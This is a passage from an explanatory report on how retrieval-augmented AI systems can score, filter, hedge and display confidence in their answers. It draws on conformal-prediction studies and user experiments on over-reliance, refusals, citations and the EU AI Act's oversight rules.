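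The tests covered biographies, mathematics and questions typed into Google, and the models always received reference text that was supposed to be sufficient. Even so, the filter kept few of the true claims when the target was high. Results would probably be worse in a system whose search sometimes fails.

The researchers also tested the method on new answers that did not resemble the graded ones. When they set the cut-off on GPT-4's answers and applied it to those of a small Qwen model, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most of all in mathematics. A builder who replaces the language model and keeps the old cut-off takes the same risk. Some scores still met the target, but they removed many more true claims, and they missed the target with other models.

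Another test replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones written by GPT-5-nano. As the proportion of false claims rose, the share of fully correct answers dropped sharply. Including the same proportion of false claims in the graded answers returned the share to the target, but left many more answers empty. The scores did not distinguish the inserted claims from true ones, so the inserted claims could be removed only by raising the cut-off for all claims.

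A small entailment model matched or beat much larger language models at scoring claims while using a small fraction of the computing power.

A builder can also avoid empty answers by lowering the target probability that an answer is free of errors. Cherian and colleagues let this target vary so that most answers kept at least 70% of their claims, and told the user which target applied. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% target removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% target kept nearly all of it. The stated targets were well calibrated. But under the cost rule, an answer with a 63% chance of being free of errors is worth showing only if *k* is below 1.7, which is low for medical advice.

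### Systems that search several times

Two studies from autumn 2026 show how much a strict target can remove when a system searches more than once. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), a model rewrites the query after each search, for up to three searches. Rehman and Yeh scored claims by similarity, much as Conformal-RAG does, and tested two older models on 60 questions from each of three sets.

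With a 95% target, GPT-4o-mini's answers to the Google questions met the guarantee 96% of the time. But only 9.7% of the answers had any claims left, and the retrieved text fully supported only 72% of those answers. Labelling them "95% guaranteed" would have badly misled users. Raising the target from 85% to 95% removed four fifths of the answers that still had claims, but the rest were no more reliable, so the highest similarity scores evidently did not mark the best-supported claims.

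The second study, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), lets the model decide whether to search again and what to search for. The results for GPT-6 Luna, a much newer model, are better but still costly.

| Target | Google questions: answers left | Fully supported among these | Trivia questions: answers left | Fully supported among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 65% | 100% | 85% |
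| 80% | 79% | 78% | 98% | 86% |
| 90% | 51% | 85% | 74% | 89% |
| 95% | 17% | 89% | 51% | 96% |

The 95% row probably looks worse than it would with larger samples. Each threshold came from only 30 graded answers, and with so few the rule picks the highest cut-off, so one bad answer could set the threshold. The support figures could be too high or too low because GPT-6 Luna checked its own claims.

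When the model chooses its own searches, a passage found by a follow-up search is scored on its similarity to that search rather than to the user's question. If the model searched for the dose after a labetalol injection, Pfizer's 200 mg passage would match that search very well and could raise the wrong claim above the cut-off.

Builders should therefore measure the error rate among the answers that users will see. If only 17% of answers pass the filter, builders need about 2,700 questions to get the roughly 460 answers required to check a 95% label.

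### What users do after a refusal

The cost rule assumed that declining is worth 0, but a user who gets no answer still has to do something. If the average value of what happens next is *v*, the system should answer only when

$$p > \frac{k+v}{1+k}$$

The table gives invented examples for *k* = 9.

| After a refusal, the user | Value of declining | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing, and comes to no harm | 0 | 90% |
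| Follows a forum post that is right 60% of the time | −3.0 | 60% |
| Asks a pharmacist who is right 98% of the time, at a cost of 0.3 in time | 0.5 | 95% |

In the second row, the threshold equals the forum's accuracy for any *k*. If users will rely on another source anyway, the system does less harm by answering whenever it is more likely than that source to be right. A strict threshold can therefore hurt the people it is supposed to protect, particularly those who have no doctor or lawyer to ask. Builders should find out what their users do after a refusal before setting one.

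Refusals are also likely to affect some topics more than others. When Cherian and colleagues corrected the cut-off for people whose biographies are rarely read, answers about those people lost more claims, while answers about famous people kept more. The same would probably happen with rare diseases, because a system has fewer documents about them. Patients with rare diseases get more wrong answers if the system uses one cut-off for all diseases, and fewer answers if it uses separate cut-offs.

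The same could happen to people who ask in a minority language, if the search matches their questions less well to documents in English. An overall refusal rate would not show this, so a better check is the share of correct answers that the system withholds from each group. Measuring that share requires experts to grade some of the withheld answers. If the system withholds 10% of correct answers about common diseases and 40% about rare ones, the best remedy is to add documents or improve the search, because lowering the threshold for rare diseases would only replace refusals with mistakes.

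### Refusal, partial answer or referral

A plain refusal is the easiest option to build, and it makes sense when the documents don't cover the question and a mistake would be serious. But it also withholds anything useful the system has found.

A partial answer gives only what the evidence supports. It can also be less specific. For example, a system that is unsure which town Abraham Lincoln was born in could still name the state. For the question about the 80-year-old, which doesn't give a country, a good partial answer would be that the usual starting dose is 100 mg twice daily under the US label and 50 mg under the British one. This is more useful than a refusal and safer than choosing one dose.

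Filtering out claims may remove something the reader needs. For example, if the system has split Pfizer's 200 mg dose and the condition attached to it into two claims, the filter may remove only the condition. This is another reason to keep conditions inside each claim. The system should also withhold the whole answer if the part that answers the question falls below the threshold.

Referring a question to a person is usually best when a mistake would be serious and someone qualified is available in time. It also takes the most staff time. With *k* = 9, the system in the 200-answer test should not answer any of the questions, and a pharmacist who spent five minutes on each would need almost 17 hours.

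The system can shorten this work by passing on the evidence it found. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) uses conformal prediction to give a reviewer two sets of passages, one supporting a claim and one contradicting it. If the search has found genuine evidence on a side, that side's set should include at least one such passage at a chosen rate, such as 90% of cases. When the researchers applied thresholds from one collection of claims to another, the rate fell up to 12.7 percentage points short of the target, so a hospital would have to set the thresholds using its own questions. For the 80-year-old's dose, the pharmacist would ideally see the American and British labels side by side and need only ask where the patient lives.

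## Choosing what to show the user

A threshold determines which answers users see, but the builder must also decide what to show with them. Suppose the system tells the doctor in Ohio to start labetalol at 100 mg twice daily, and the answer scores 91%. The builder could print the number, replace it with a confidence label, hedge the sentence, mark individual claims, quote the US drug label, or add nothing and rely on refusals to stop bad answers.

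| Display | What it claims | Data it needs | How users can misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "91% likely to be right" | About 91 in 100 answers with this score are right | Hundreds of graded answers with similar scores | As the share of the answer that is right, or how closely it matches the source |
| "High confidence" | Answers with this label are right more often than others | Enough graded answers to measure accuracy at each level | As a sign that someone has checked the answer |
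| "The dose is probably 100 mg" | The same as a label | The same, plus evidence of how readers understand the words | As politeness or legal caution |
| Marks on single claims | The evidence is stronger for some claims than for others | A checker with known error rates | As a sign that every claim without a warning is true |
| Source excerpt | These words appear in this document | A program that compares the quotation with the source | As proof that the passage applies to this patient |
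| Refusals only | The withheld answer scored too low | A tested score and a threshold | As a sign that no answer exists, or that every answer shown is safe |

Labels and hedges can be less precise than percentages, but they still need testing because they imply that some answers are more reliable than others. If "high confidence" answers are right 82% of the time and "low confidence" ones 79%, the labels suggest a difference that barely exists.

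### What people take "confidence" to mean

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Greta Warren and colleagues studied how American chatbot users understand these displays, using eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 people and an experiment with 5,151.

The interviewees, aged 16 to 29, all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

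How carefully users check an answer may depend on how they interpret its confidence score. Someone who takes a score of 85% to mean "already checked" has little reason to open the source, while someone who takes it as a 15% risk of error might well open it.

Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, though some found a percentage vague without an explanation of where it came from. Interviewees also wanted sources, preferably with the relevant excerpt. A builder could explain the number with a sentence such as "Pharmacists checked 500 answers with scores like this one, and 455 were right", although the study did not test such a sentence.

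In the survey, 79% of respondents said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health, and 77% said the same of legal matters. But asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. Respondents more often searched online or reviewed the chatbot's sources.

### A high-confidence label on a wrong answer

Each person in the experiment saw one screenshot of a question and an answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the oral dose of labetalol. Some people saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg.

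The answer appeared with one of six displays:

- no indicator
- a high- or low-confidence label
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- source icons
- source icons with confident or doubtful wording

On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the stated confidence affected people's ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. Confidence and correctness did not interact significantly, which suggests that high confidence raised the ratings of wrong answers about as much as those of right ones. If so, a wrong answer with high confidence looked roughly as accurate as a right answer with low confidence.

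Both effects were small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. The 3.62 is the average for low-confidence displays, so it doesn't show how much a high-confidence label adds to an unlabeled answer.

The format mattered even less. Perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between formats after correction for the number of comparisons. Initial trust was slightly higher with the plain label than with the percentage, although interviewees preferred percentages. The effect of format on trust disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

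Trust fell further after high-confidence answers than after low-confidence ones, and the researchers suggest indicators should perhaps err toward lower scores. But a score that is deliberately too low is also miscalibrated and can lead users to reject good answers.

The experiment measured first impressions of a single screenshot. Participants did not have to choose a dose and could not click on a source. The data are from June 2025. People who see the same indicator every day may learn how much to trust it, or may stop noticing it.

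### First-person and impersonal hedges

In an older experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedged wording. In September 2023, they gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For two groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

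| What people saw | Agreed with the AI answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person group differed significantly from the people who saw no hedges. The gain came mainly from questions the AI got wrong, where people's accuracy rose from 33.0% to 47.8%. That was still well below the 64.7% accuracy of people who had no AI answers.

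Microsoft's design guidance page, *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, cites *I'm Not Sure, But…* in support of first-person hedges as a way to reduce over-reliance, and warns that such measures can backfire. However, the study is better evidence for hedging than for the first person in particular. Agreement and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two hedged groups. Within each group, an impersonal hedge lowered agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, while a first-person hedge lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not a significant drop. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system.

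People who saw impersonal hedges were also more likely to blame conflicting sources or a hard question (51.5%, against 41.3% with first-person hedges). Those who saw first-person hedges more often blamed the system's own limits (20.7%, against 7.4%). A few suspected that the hedges were there to avoid liability. It therefore seems sensible to state the cause of the uncertainty, such as "The US and UK labels give different doses", rather than just "I'm not sure", so that a doctor knows what to check.

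Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". All the rates it lists are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" are 32 points apart.

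A hedge is useful only if it appears on the answers that warrant it. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged whether an AI system had placed the correct piece in a puzzle. With generic messages, they rated right and wrong moves the same. With hedged messages, they rated right moves 28 points higher than wrong ones on a 100-point scale. The gap was only 9 points in an exploratory group where the model itself had hedged the messages. Messages that described the piece without a hedge produced a gap of 17 points, probably because they gave people something to check.

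### Fitting the words to the score

If the system hedges according to a calibrated score, the builder needs to know what probability each phrase conveys. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes these probabilities from a meta-analysis of 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". But *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) points out that people attach substantially different numbers to the same words. If half of a system's users read "likely" as 60% and half as 90%, the average of 75% doesn't match any user's interpretation.

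Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, represent each phrase by the whole spread of probabilities that readers might attach to it. They use a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters:

$$\text{mean: } \mu = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \text{concentration: } \kappa = \alpha+\beta$$

The mean is the average reading, and a high concentration means that readers largely agree. The method, RALC, has four steps:

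1. A model writes each hedging phrase into 20 sentences that nobody can verify, such as "The neighbour is home." Three small language models rate how confident each sentence sounds, and the researchers fit a Beta distribution to the ratings.
2. The system estimates its confidence in an answer, for example by sampling 20 answers and counting how many have the same meaning.
3. Platt scaling, fitted on graded answers, corrects the mean and leaves the concentration unchanged.
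4. The system finds the five phrases with the closest distributions, and a model rewrites the answer using them as a guide.

For example, if 17 of 20 samples agree, the distribution has α = 17 and β = 3, and its mean is 85%. If graded answers show that such answers are right only 60% of the time, the corrected distribution has α = 12 and β = 8, and the system looks for phrases that readers place near 60%. The concentration is 20 in both cases because it equals the number of samples, so with this signal it does not measure whether readers agree.

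The researchers tested five open models on three sets of questions. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between how confident the answers sounded and how often they were right. RALC used agreement among samples as its signal.

| Questions | Original wording | Model told to hedge when unsure | RALC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 21 | 18 | 10 |
| About a given passage (SQuAD 2.0) | 32 | 31 | 13 |
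| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 37 | 35 | 20 |

Telling a model to hedge did little, so builders should not expect a prompt instruction to produce well-calibrated wording. RALC roughly halved the calibration gap, but the confidence expressed in its rewritten answers still distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.66.

The "readers" of the rewritten answers were the same three small models that had rated the phrases, not people. The models' ratings followed human ratings closely on a public test set (a rank correlation of 0.85), but their instructions included human ratings from the same source, which may have improved the match.

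Rewriting a whole medical answer also gives a model another chance to omit a condition. A simpler design would leave the answer unchanged and have the system's code add one of a few fixed sentences, each tested on real users.

### Marks on words, claims and quotations

A single score doesn't show the doctor whether to doubt the 100 mg dose or the 14-day wait. Marks on parts of the answer can show this, although *U-Lens* (2026) notes that readers of a long answer must still work out which uncertain parts matter for their task. The builder can help by marking the dose and leaving the background sentences unmarked.

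More detail doesn't always make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed 192 people AI answers to medical questions, half of which were wrong. Shading uncertain words in red raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. A diagram with a score for each step of the argument left agreement unchanged, but people clicked fewer links and searched less, perhaps because the diagram itself felt like a check. No display improved participants' accuracy. The shading was based on token probabilities, which partly measure word choice, so the result may not apply to marks from a support checker.

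A mark on a quotation shows only how closely it matches the source, which is easier to test. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system that helped 26 creative professionals develop climate stories from 162 documents. Its answers contained quotations meant to be word for word. A program compared each one with the source and underlined it in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial match and red for a weak one. Clicking the underlined text opened the document at that place. Each participant also used a version with numbered citations but no colours or clickable quotations.

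The program marked 84 of the 1,340 quotations yellow or red, and the researchers confirmed that 79 of these were faulty. The model had fabricated 37 and attributed 36 to the wrong source, and six were paraphrases. The researchers did not report a similar check of the green quotations, so the number of faulty ones that the program missed is unknown. A program that accepts near matches could give a green line to a quotation with one wrong digit, an error that would be especially dangerous in a drug dose.

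People liked the colours. One called them an "easy traffic light system, which I'm slightly obsessed with now". Average trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale, and the average number of times each person hovered over a citation rose from 3.5 to 21.4. But 95% of those hovers were on the coloured quotations, which the plain version did not have. Total hovers over the numbered citations fell from 90 to 30. The rise in the number of sources people opened, from 1.8 to 2.6 each, could be due to chance.

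Xu and colleagues found that participants hovered more often per quotation over red and yellow lines than over green ones, so the colours seem to have directed attention to the right places. But a green line means only that the words are in the source. Pfizer's "recommended initial dose" of 200 mg would get a green line even in an answer about a patient who has never had the injection. The mark should therefore be labelled "exact quotation" rather than "verified", and the excerpt should include the sentence that states which patients the dose is for. The lines also need symbols, because many colour-blind people can't tell red from green, and none of the study's 26 participants reported being colour-blind.

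The study also illustrates a drawback of showing only a refusal. One participant had expected a partial answer and described the replies that there was not enough information as "hard stops".

### What current products show

Most products show either evidence or a general warning. *When Should I Trust This?* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini present sources as citations or links. Villavicencio and colleagues write that warnings about AI mistakes are ubiquitous on the major platforms. Google, for example, advises users to double-check its overviews.

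Neither display requires the provider to estimate the chance that a particular answer is right, which may be why they are so common. Microsoft's guidance, which sensibly recommends matching the precision of the display to the performance of the system, goes further with an example sentence beginning "I am 60% confident that". A number in a sentence needs the same testing as a number displayed beside it.

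### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use (Article 15). The instructions must also explain the system's limitations, give its performance for particular groups of people where appropriate, and help the organisation using it interpret the output (Article 13). Both articles concern the system as a whole, and neither requires a confidence score on each answer.

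Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override it. A percentage that half of its users take to mean "already checked" would fit badly with that duty. Kim, Liao and colleagues described the draft article as requiring providers to develop and evaluate ways to prevent over-reliance. The adopted text requires less, since people can be aware that they tend to over-rely on a system and still do so.

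These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed most of the obligations for high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Those products include medical devices, according to the National Law Review.

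The high-risk class covers only some of the systems used in these fields. It includes systems that grade students or decide on admissions, and systems that help judges research and apply the law. A chatbot that explains homework or a research tool for a law firm would usually fall outside it.

### Matching the display to the evidence

A percentage should be no more precise than the test behind it. If 90 of 100 graded answers were right, the true accuracy could be from 83% to 94%, so printing "91%" on one answer and "88%" on another would suggest a difference the builder has no evidence for. The builder could more honestly print "about 9 in 10", but would need a larger test even for that if users will act on the answers without checking them.

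The table assumes that users can also open the sources. Where more than one row applies, the builder should follow the most cautious one.

| Evidence behind the score | Defensible display | Show a number? |
|---|---|---|
| No graded answers from this system | Source excerpts with their conditions, dates and countries | No |
| A tested support checker, but no test of whether the answers are true | Marks such as "found in the US label" and "not found in the US label" | No, because support is not the chance of being right |
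| A score that hardly separates right answers from wrong ones | A statement of the system's overall accuracy, with the kind of questions tested | Only the overall figure |
| A score that ranks answers well, but too few graded answers to fix a percentage | Two levels, such as "usually right" and "check before use", with a measured difference between them | No |
| Several hundred graded answers near this score, with similar accuracy in the groups that errors would harm most | A rounded percentage, with a sentence explaining what it means | Yes |
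| The same test, but from before a change of model, documents or users | Source excerpts until a new test is complete | No |
| A long answer, with a score tested only on single claims | Marks on the claims that matter most | Only beside those claims |
| A score below the threshold | A partial answer, a referral or a refusal with its reason | No |
| Sources that conflict because the question leaves out a detail | Both answers, with the detail that decides between them | No |

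## Testing whether people rely on the indicator correctly

A confidence indicator can match the evidence behind it and still lead people to worse decisions. The builder has to test for this by running a trial that gives users right and wrong answers, with and without the indicator, and records what they do.

### What to measure

In an invented trial, doctors see 100 answers, 80 of them right. Without an indicator, they accept 76 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. With it, they accept 68 right answers and 8 wrong ones. They spend five minutes on each answer they reject and find the correct answer in half of those cases.

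| Measure | Without indicator | With indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance (wrong answers accepted) | 14 of 20, or 70% | 8 of 20, or 40% |
| Under-reliance (right answers rejected) | 4 of 80, or 5% | 12 of 80, or 15% |
| Answers rejected | 10 | 24 |
| Final accuracy | 76 + 5 = 81% | 68 + 12 = 80% |
| Time spent on rejected answers | 50 minutes | 2 hours |

With this indicator, the doctors reject three times as many right answers, spend more than twice as long checking, and end up slightly less accurate. A builder who measured only over-reliance would still call the indicator a success.

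If people accept *A* right answers out of *N*, reject *R* answers and find the correct answer in a share *r* of those, then

$$\text{final accuracy} = \frac{A + rR}{N}$$

With these figures, the indicator raises accuracy only if *r* is above 57%. An indicator can show which answers a doctor should doubt, but not the correct dose.

Final accuracy also gives all mistakes equal weight. If a doctor who rejects a correct dose loses only five minutes, while one who accepts a wrong dose harms a patient, the trial should give the second mistake more weight.

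### How to design the trial

One group should see the same answers without the indicator, so the builder can tell what the indicator changed, and another should work without the AI system. In the experiment on hedged wording, people without AI answers were right more often than people who saw unhedged AI answers, which comparing only the displays would have missed.

It helps to have people give their own answer before they see the system's. A doctor who would have chosen 100 mg anyway hasn't relied on the system by agreeing with it. But committing to an answer may make people more reluctant to change it, so some participants should go straight to the system's answer, as they would at work.

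The trial also needs enough wrong answers. If the system is right 95% of the time, 40 doctors who each see 25 answers will see only 50 mistakes in total. The builder can plant more, but too many will make people unusually suspicious. The planted mistakes should be ones the system actually made, shown with the scores it gave them. If every planted mistake has a low score, the trial tests a much better indicator than the one the builder has.

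Participants need a reason to care whether their decisions are correct. Someone who receives a few dollars for fifteen minutes of trivia loses nothing by accepting a wrong answer. A trial can safely create some stakes by using fictional patients, paying participants for correct final decisions, and requiring them to spend time if they want to check an answer.

The number of decisions needed depends on the measure. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall in over-reliance from 70% to 40%, each group has to judge about 42 wrong answers. Detecting the rise in under-reliance from 5% to 15% takes about 140 right answers per group. Detecting the one-point loss in final accuracy would take about 25,000 decisions per group, and more if each person makes many of them, because one person's decisions tend to be alike. Small trials can therefore easily show that an indicator reduces over-reliance while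 missing its harms.

### When confidence labels are right or wrong

Over-reliance on machines is an old problem that psychologists call automation bias. People accept automated advice and make mistakes that careful supervision would have prevented. The opposite is algorithm aversion, in which people avoid a useful system, often after seeing it make a mistake.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how confidence labels affect both. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. People answered, saw advice from a simulated AI system labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice was right on ten puzzles. The label matched the accuracy of the advice on eight puzzles, with high confidence for right advice and low for wrong. It was reversed on seven and medium on the other five.

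After people saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the labels matched and by 2 points when the labels were reversed.

The researchers measured automation bias as the ratio of how often people gave up a right answer for the system's wrong one to how often they kept it. The ratio was 0.14 when the wrong advice had a low-confidence label and 0.46 when it had a high-confidence label, so most people who started with the right answer kept it even then. A similar ratio for people who kept a wrong answer despite right advice was 0.54 when the right advice had a high-confidence label and 6.29 when the labels were reversed. Low-confidence labels thus made people much more likely to reject right advice, which counts against making an indicator deliberately cautious, at least for users who already have an answer of their own.

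The 20-point gain shows what a perfect indicator might achieve. In the matching cases, every high-confidence answer was right and every low-confidence answer was wrong, whereas one in five answers with a calibrated score of 80% is wrong. The experiment also had no condition without labels, so it can't show that labels are better than no labels. Because each label always went with the same puzzles, some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

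People rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the label matched the advice made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). A builder who chose the indicator that users rated most useful would therefore probably pick an overconfident one. Fregosi and colleagues cite earlier work in which overstated confidence sometimes improved people's accuracy, but warn against relying on this where mistakes are serious.

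### What readers infer from the text

An answer conveys confidence even without an indicator. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 122 people how likely answers from three now-old models were to be right. Each answer came with the model's explanation. The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, while people's estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. On multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

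Another 179 people saw versions that differed in wording and length. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest versions were a single sentence, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for single sentences. A trial that compares two displays should keep the answers the same length, or it may measure the effect of length instead.

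The researchers then looked only at the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence. People's estimates there were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful without knowing the correct one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people adopted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. If the doctors in the invented trial resolved only a third of the rejected cases correctly, the indicator would lower their accuracy from 79% to 76%.

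The same words can also have different effects in different languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* describes an experiment with bilingual people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 people in each group. In both of their languages, they saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. The researchers multiplied how often people relied on confident openings by how often GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong.

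| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on confident openings | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated risk of over-reliance | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese than in English. But the same people relied more on hedged replies in Japanese than in English, so the hedges gave less protection.

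The last row is only a rough guide. It combines errors on exam questions with reliance on geography questions, and it assumes that people accept confident answers as readily when they are wrong as when they are right. The participants never saw an answer that might have looked implausible. Still, a hospital that translates "probably" into Japanese can't assume that the results of its English trial apply to the Japanese version.

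### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Most retrieved answers come with supporting text and links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the two separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, along with replies from a fictional AI system that was right half the time. Some replies included only an explanation, some only links to three sources, some both, and some neither.

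The last column of the table projects the results to a system that is right 80% of the time, assuming people would behave the same way.

| With the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy, system 50% right | Final accuracy, system 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% | 58% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 66% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 65% |
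| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% | 69% |

(People accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Sources alone protected people best from mistakes, but with the more accurate system people would do better with both sources and explanations, because they would reject fewer right answers. The display that works best in a trial with many planted errors may therefore not work best in actual use.

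Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When the system was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links and didn't click. Part of that difference may be because careful people click more. People who clicked still got most of these questions wrong, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

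Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions were not assigned at random, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues suggest automatically detecting and highlighting such contradictions. This seems worth testing, since people usually accepted the wrong answers despite the contradictions.

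### Citations that raise trust without supporting the answer

The benefit of sources may disappear when the links are bad. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed Google's AI Overviews to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Adding links raised trust in the answers just as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. However, the rise was clear for only three of the nine questions, and not for those on vaccines or health care, so the effect may be weaker in medicine.

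The same experiment tested coloured highlighting of the model's certainty. Trust fell when the display marked only uncertain text, in orange, and fell less when it also marked confident text in green. But people who saw the highlighting clicked less and spent less time on the answers. A builder who measured only trust might have concluded that highlighting made people more careful.

People can penalise bad citations when they notice them. In the experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), people who had checked an answer's random citations trusted it no more than an answer without citations. But participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, and checking meant only holding the mouse over a citation to see its address.

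Preferences between rival chatbots are less consistent. In *Search Arena*, people preferred answers with more citations almost as strongly when the citations were irrelevant as when they supported the claims. In *SciArena* (2025), which collected votes on answers to scientific questions, people clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges of research answers preferred fewer citations from a wider range of sources and marked answers down when the citations didn't match the reference list. People who care about the sources may well look at them more closely. A builder therefore needs to test the indicator on its intended users and include some citations that don't support the answer.

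### How often people visibly question answers

Experiments show how people behave when they know they are being studied. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) instead examined real chatbot conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to give to researchers. It used a language model to classify 368,644 user replies to answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of these replies, the user asked for support ("Are you sure?") or disputed the answer.

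This questioning was concentrated in some conversations. Among conversations with at least five such replies, the tenth with the most questioning had questioning rates above 70%. Conversations with this much questioning were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing. Hedged answers drew only slightly more requests for support than other answers.

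People did not necessarily rely on the other 71.3% of answers. The logs record only what people typed to the chatbot, so someone who opened a source or asked a pharmacist and then continued the conversation counts as having accepted the answer. The sample also leaves out everyone who read an answer and closed the window, as a doctor in a hurry might after looking up a dose. Users who disputed an answer may have been wrong, and the researchers did not know which answers were right, so they could not measure over-reliance or under-reliance.

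The figure is also a poor guide to systems that show their sources. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address in the released records, which may omit links that users saw. The classification is also uncertain. One person checked 200 replies that the model had labelled as requests for support and agreed with 89% of the labels, then checked 200 labelled as disputes and agreed with 92%, but nobody measured how many requests and disputes the model had missed.

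A builder can learn more from the system's logs by recording clicks on sources and having experts grade a sample of the answers. A hospital could also compare the doses in wrong answers with the doses its doctors then prescribed.

### Ways to reduce over-reliance

There is less evidence on remedies than on the problem. One remedy is to have people answer before they see the advice. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. Biswas and Lin cite earlier work suggesting that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance but takes effort. Fregosi and colleagues had everyone answer first, so we can't tell from their results whether it helped. People in their study often kept their own wrong answers when correct advice had a low-confidence label, which may be a drawback of answering first. The method makes more sense for a doctor weighing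 a diagnosis than for a patient who has no idea of the answer.

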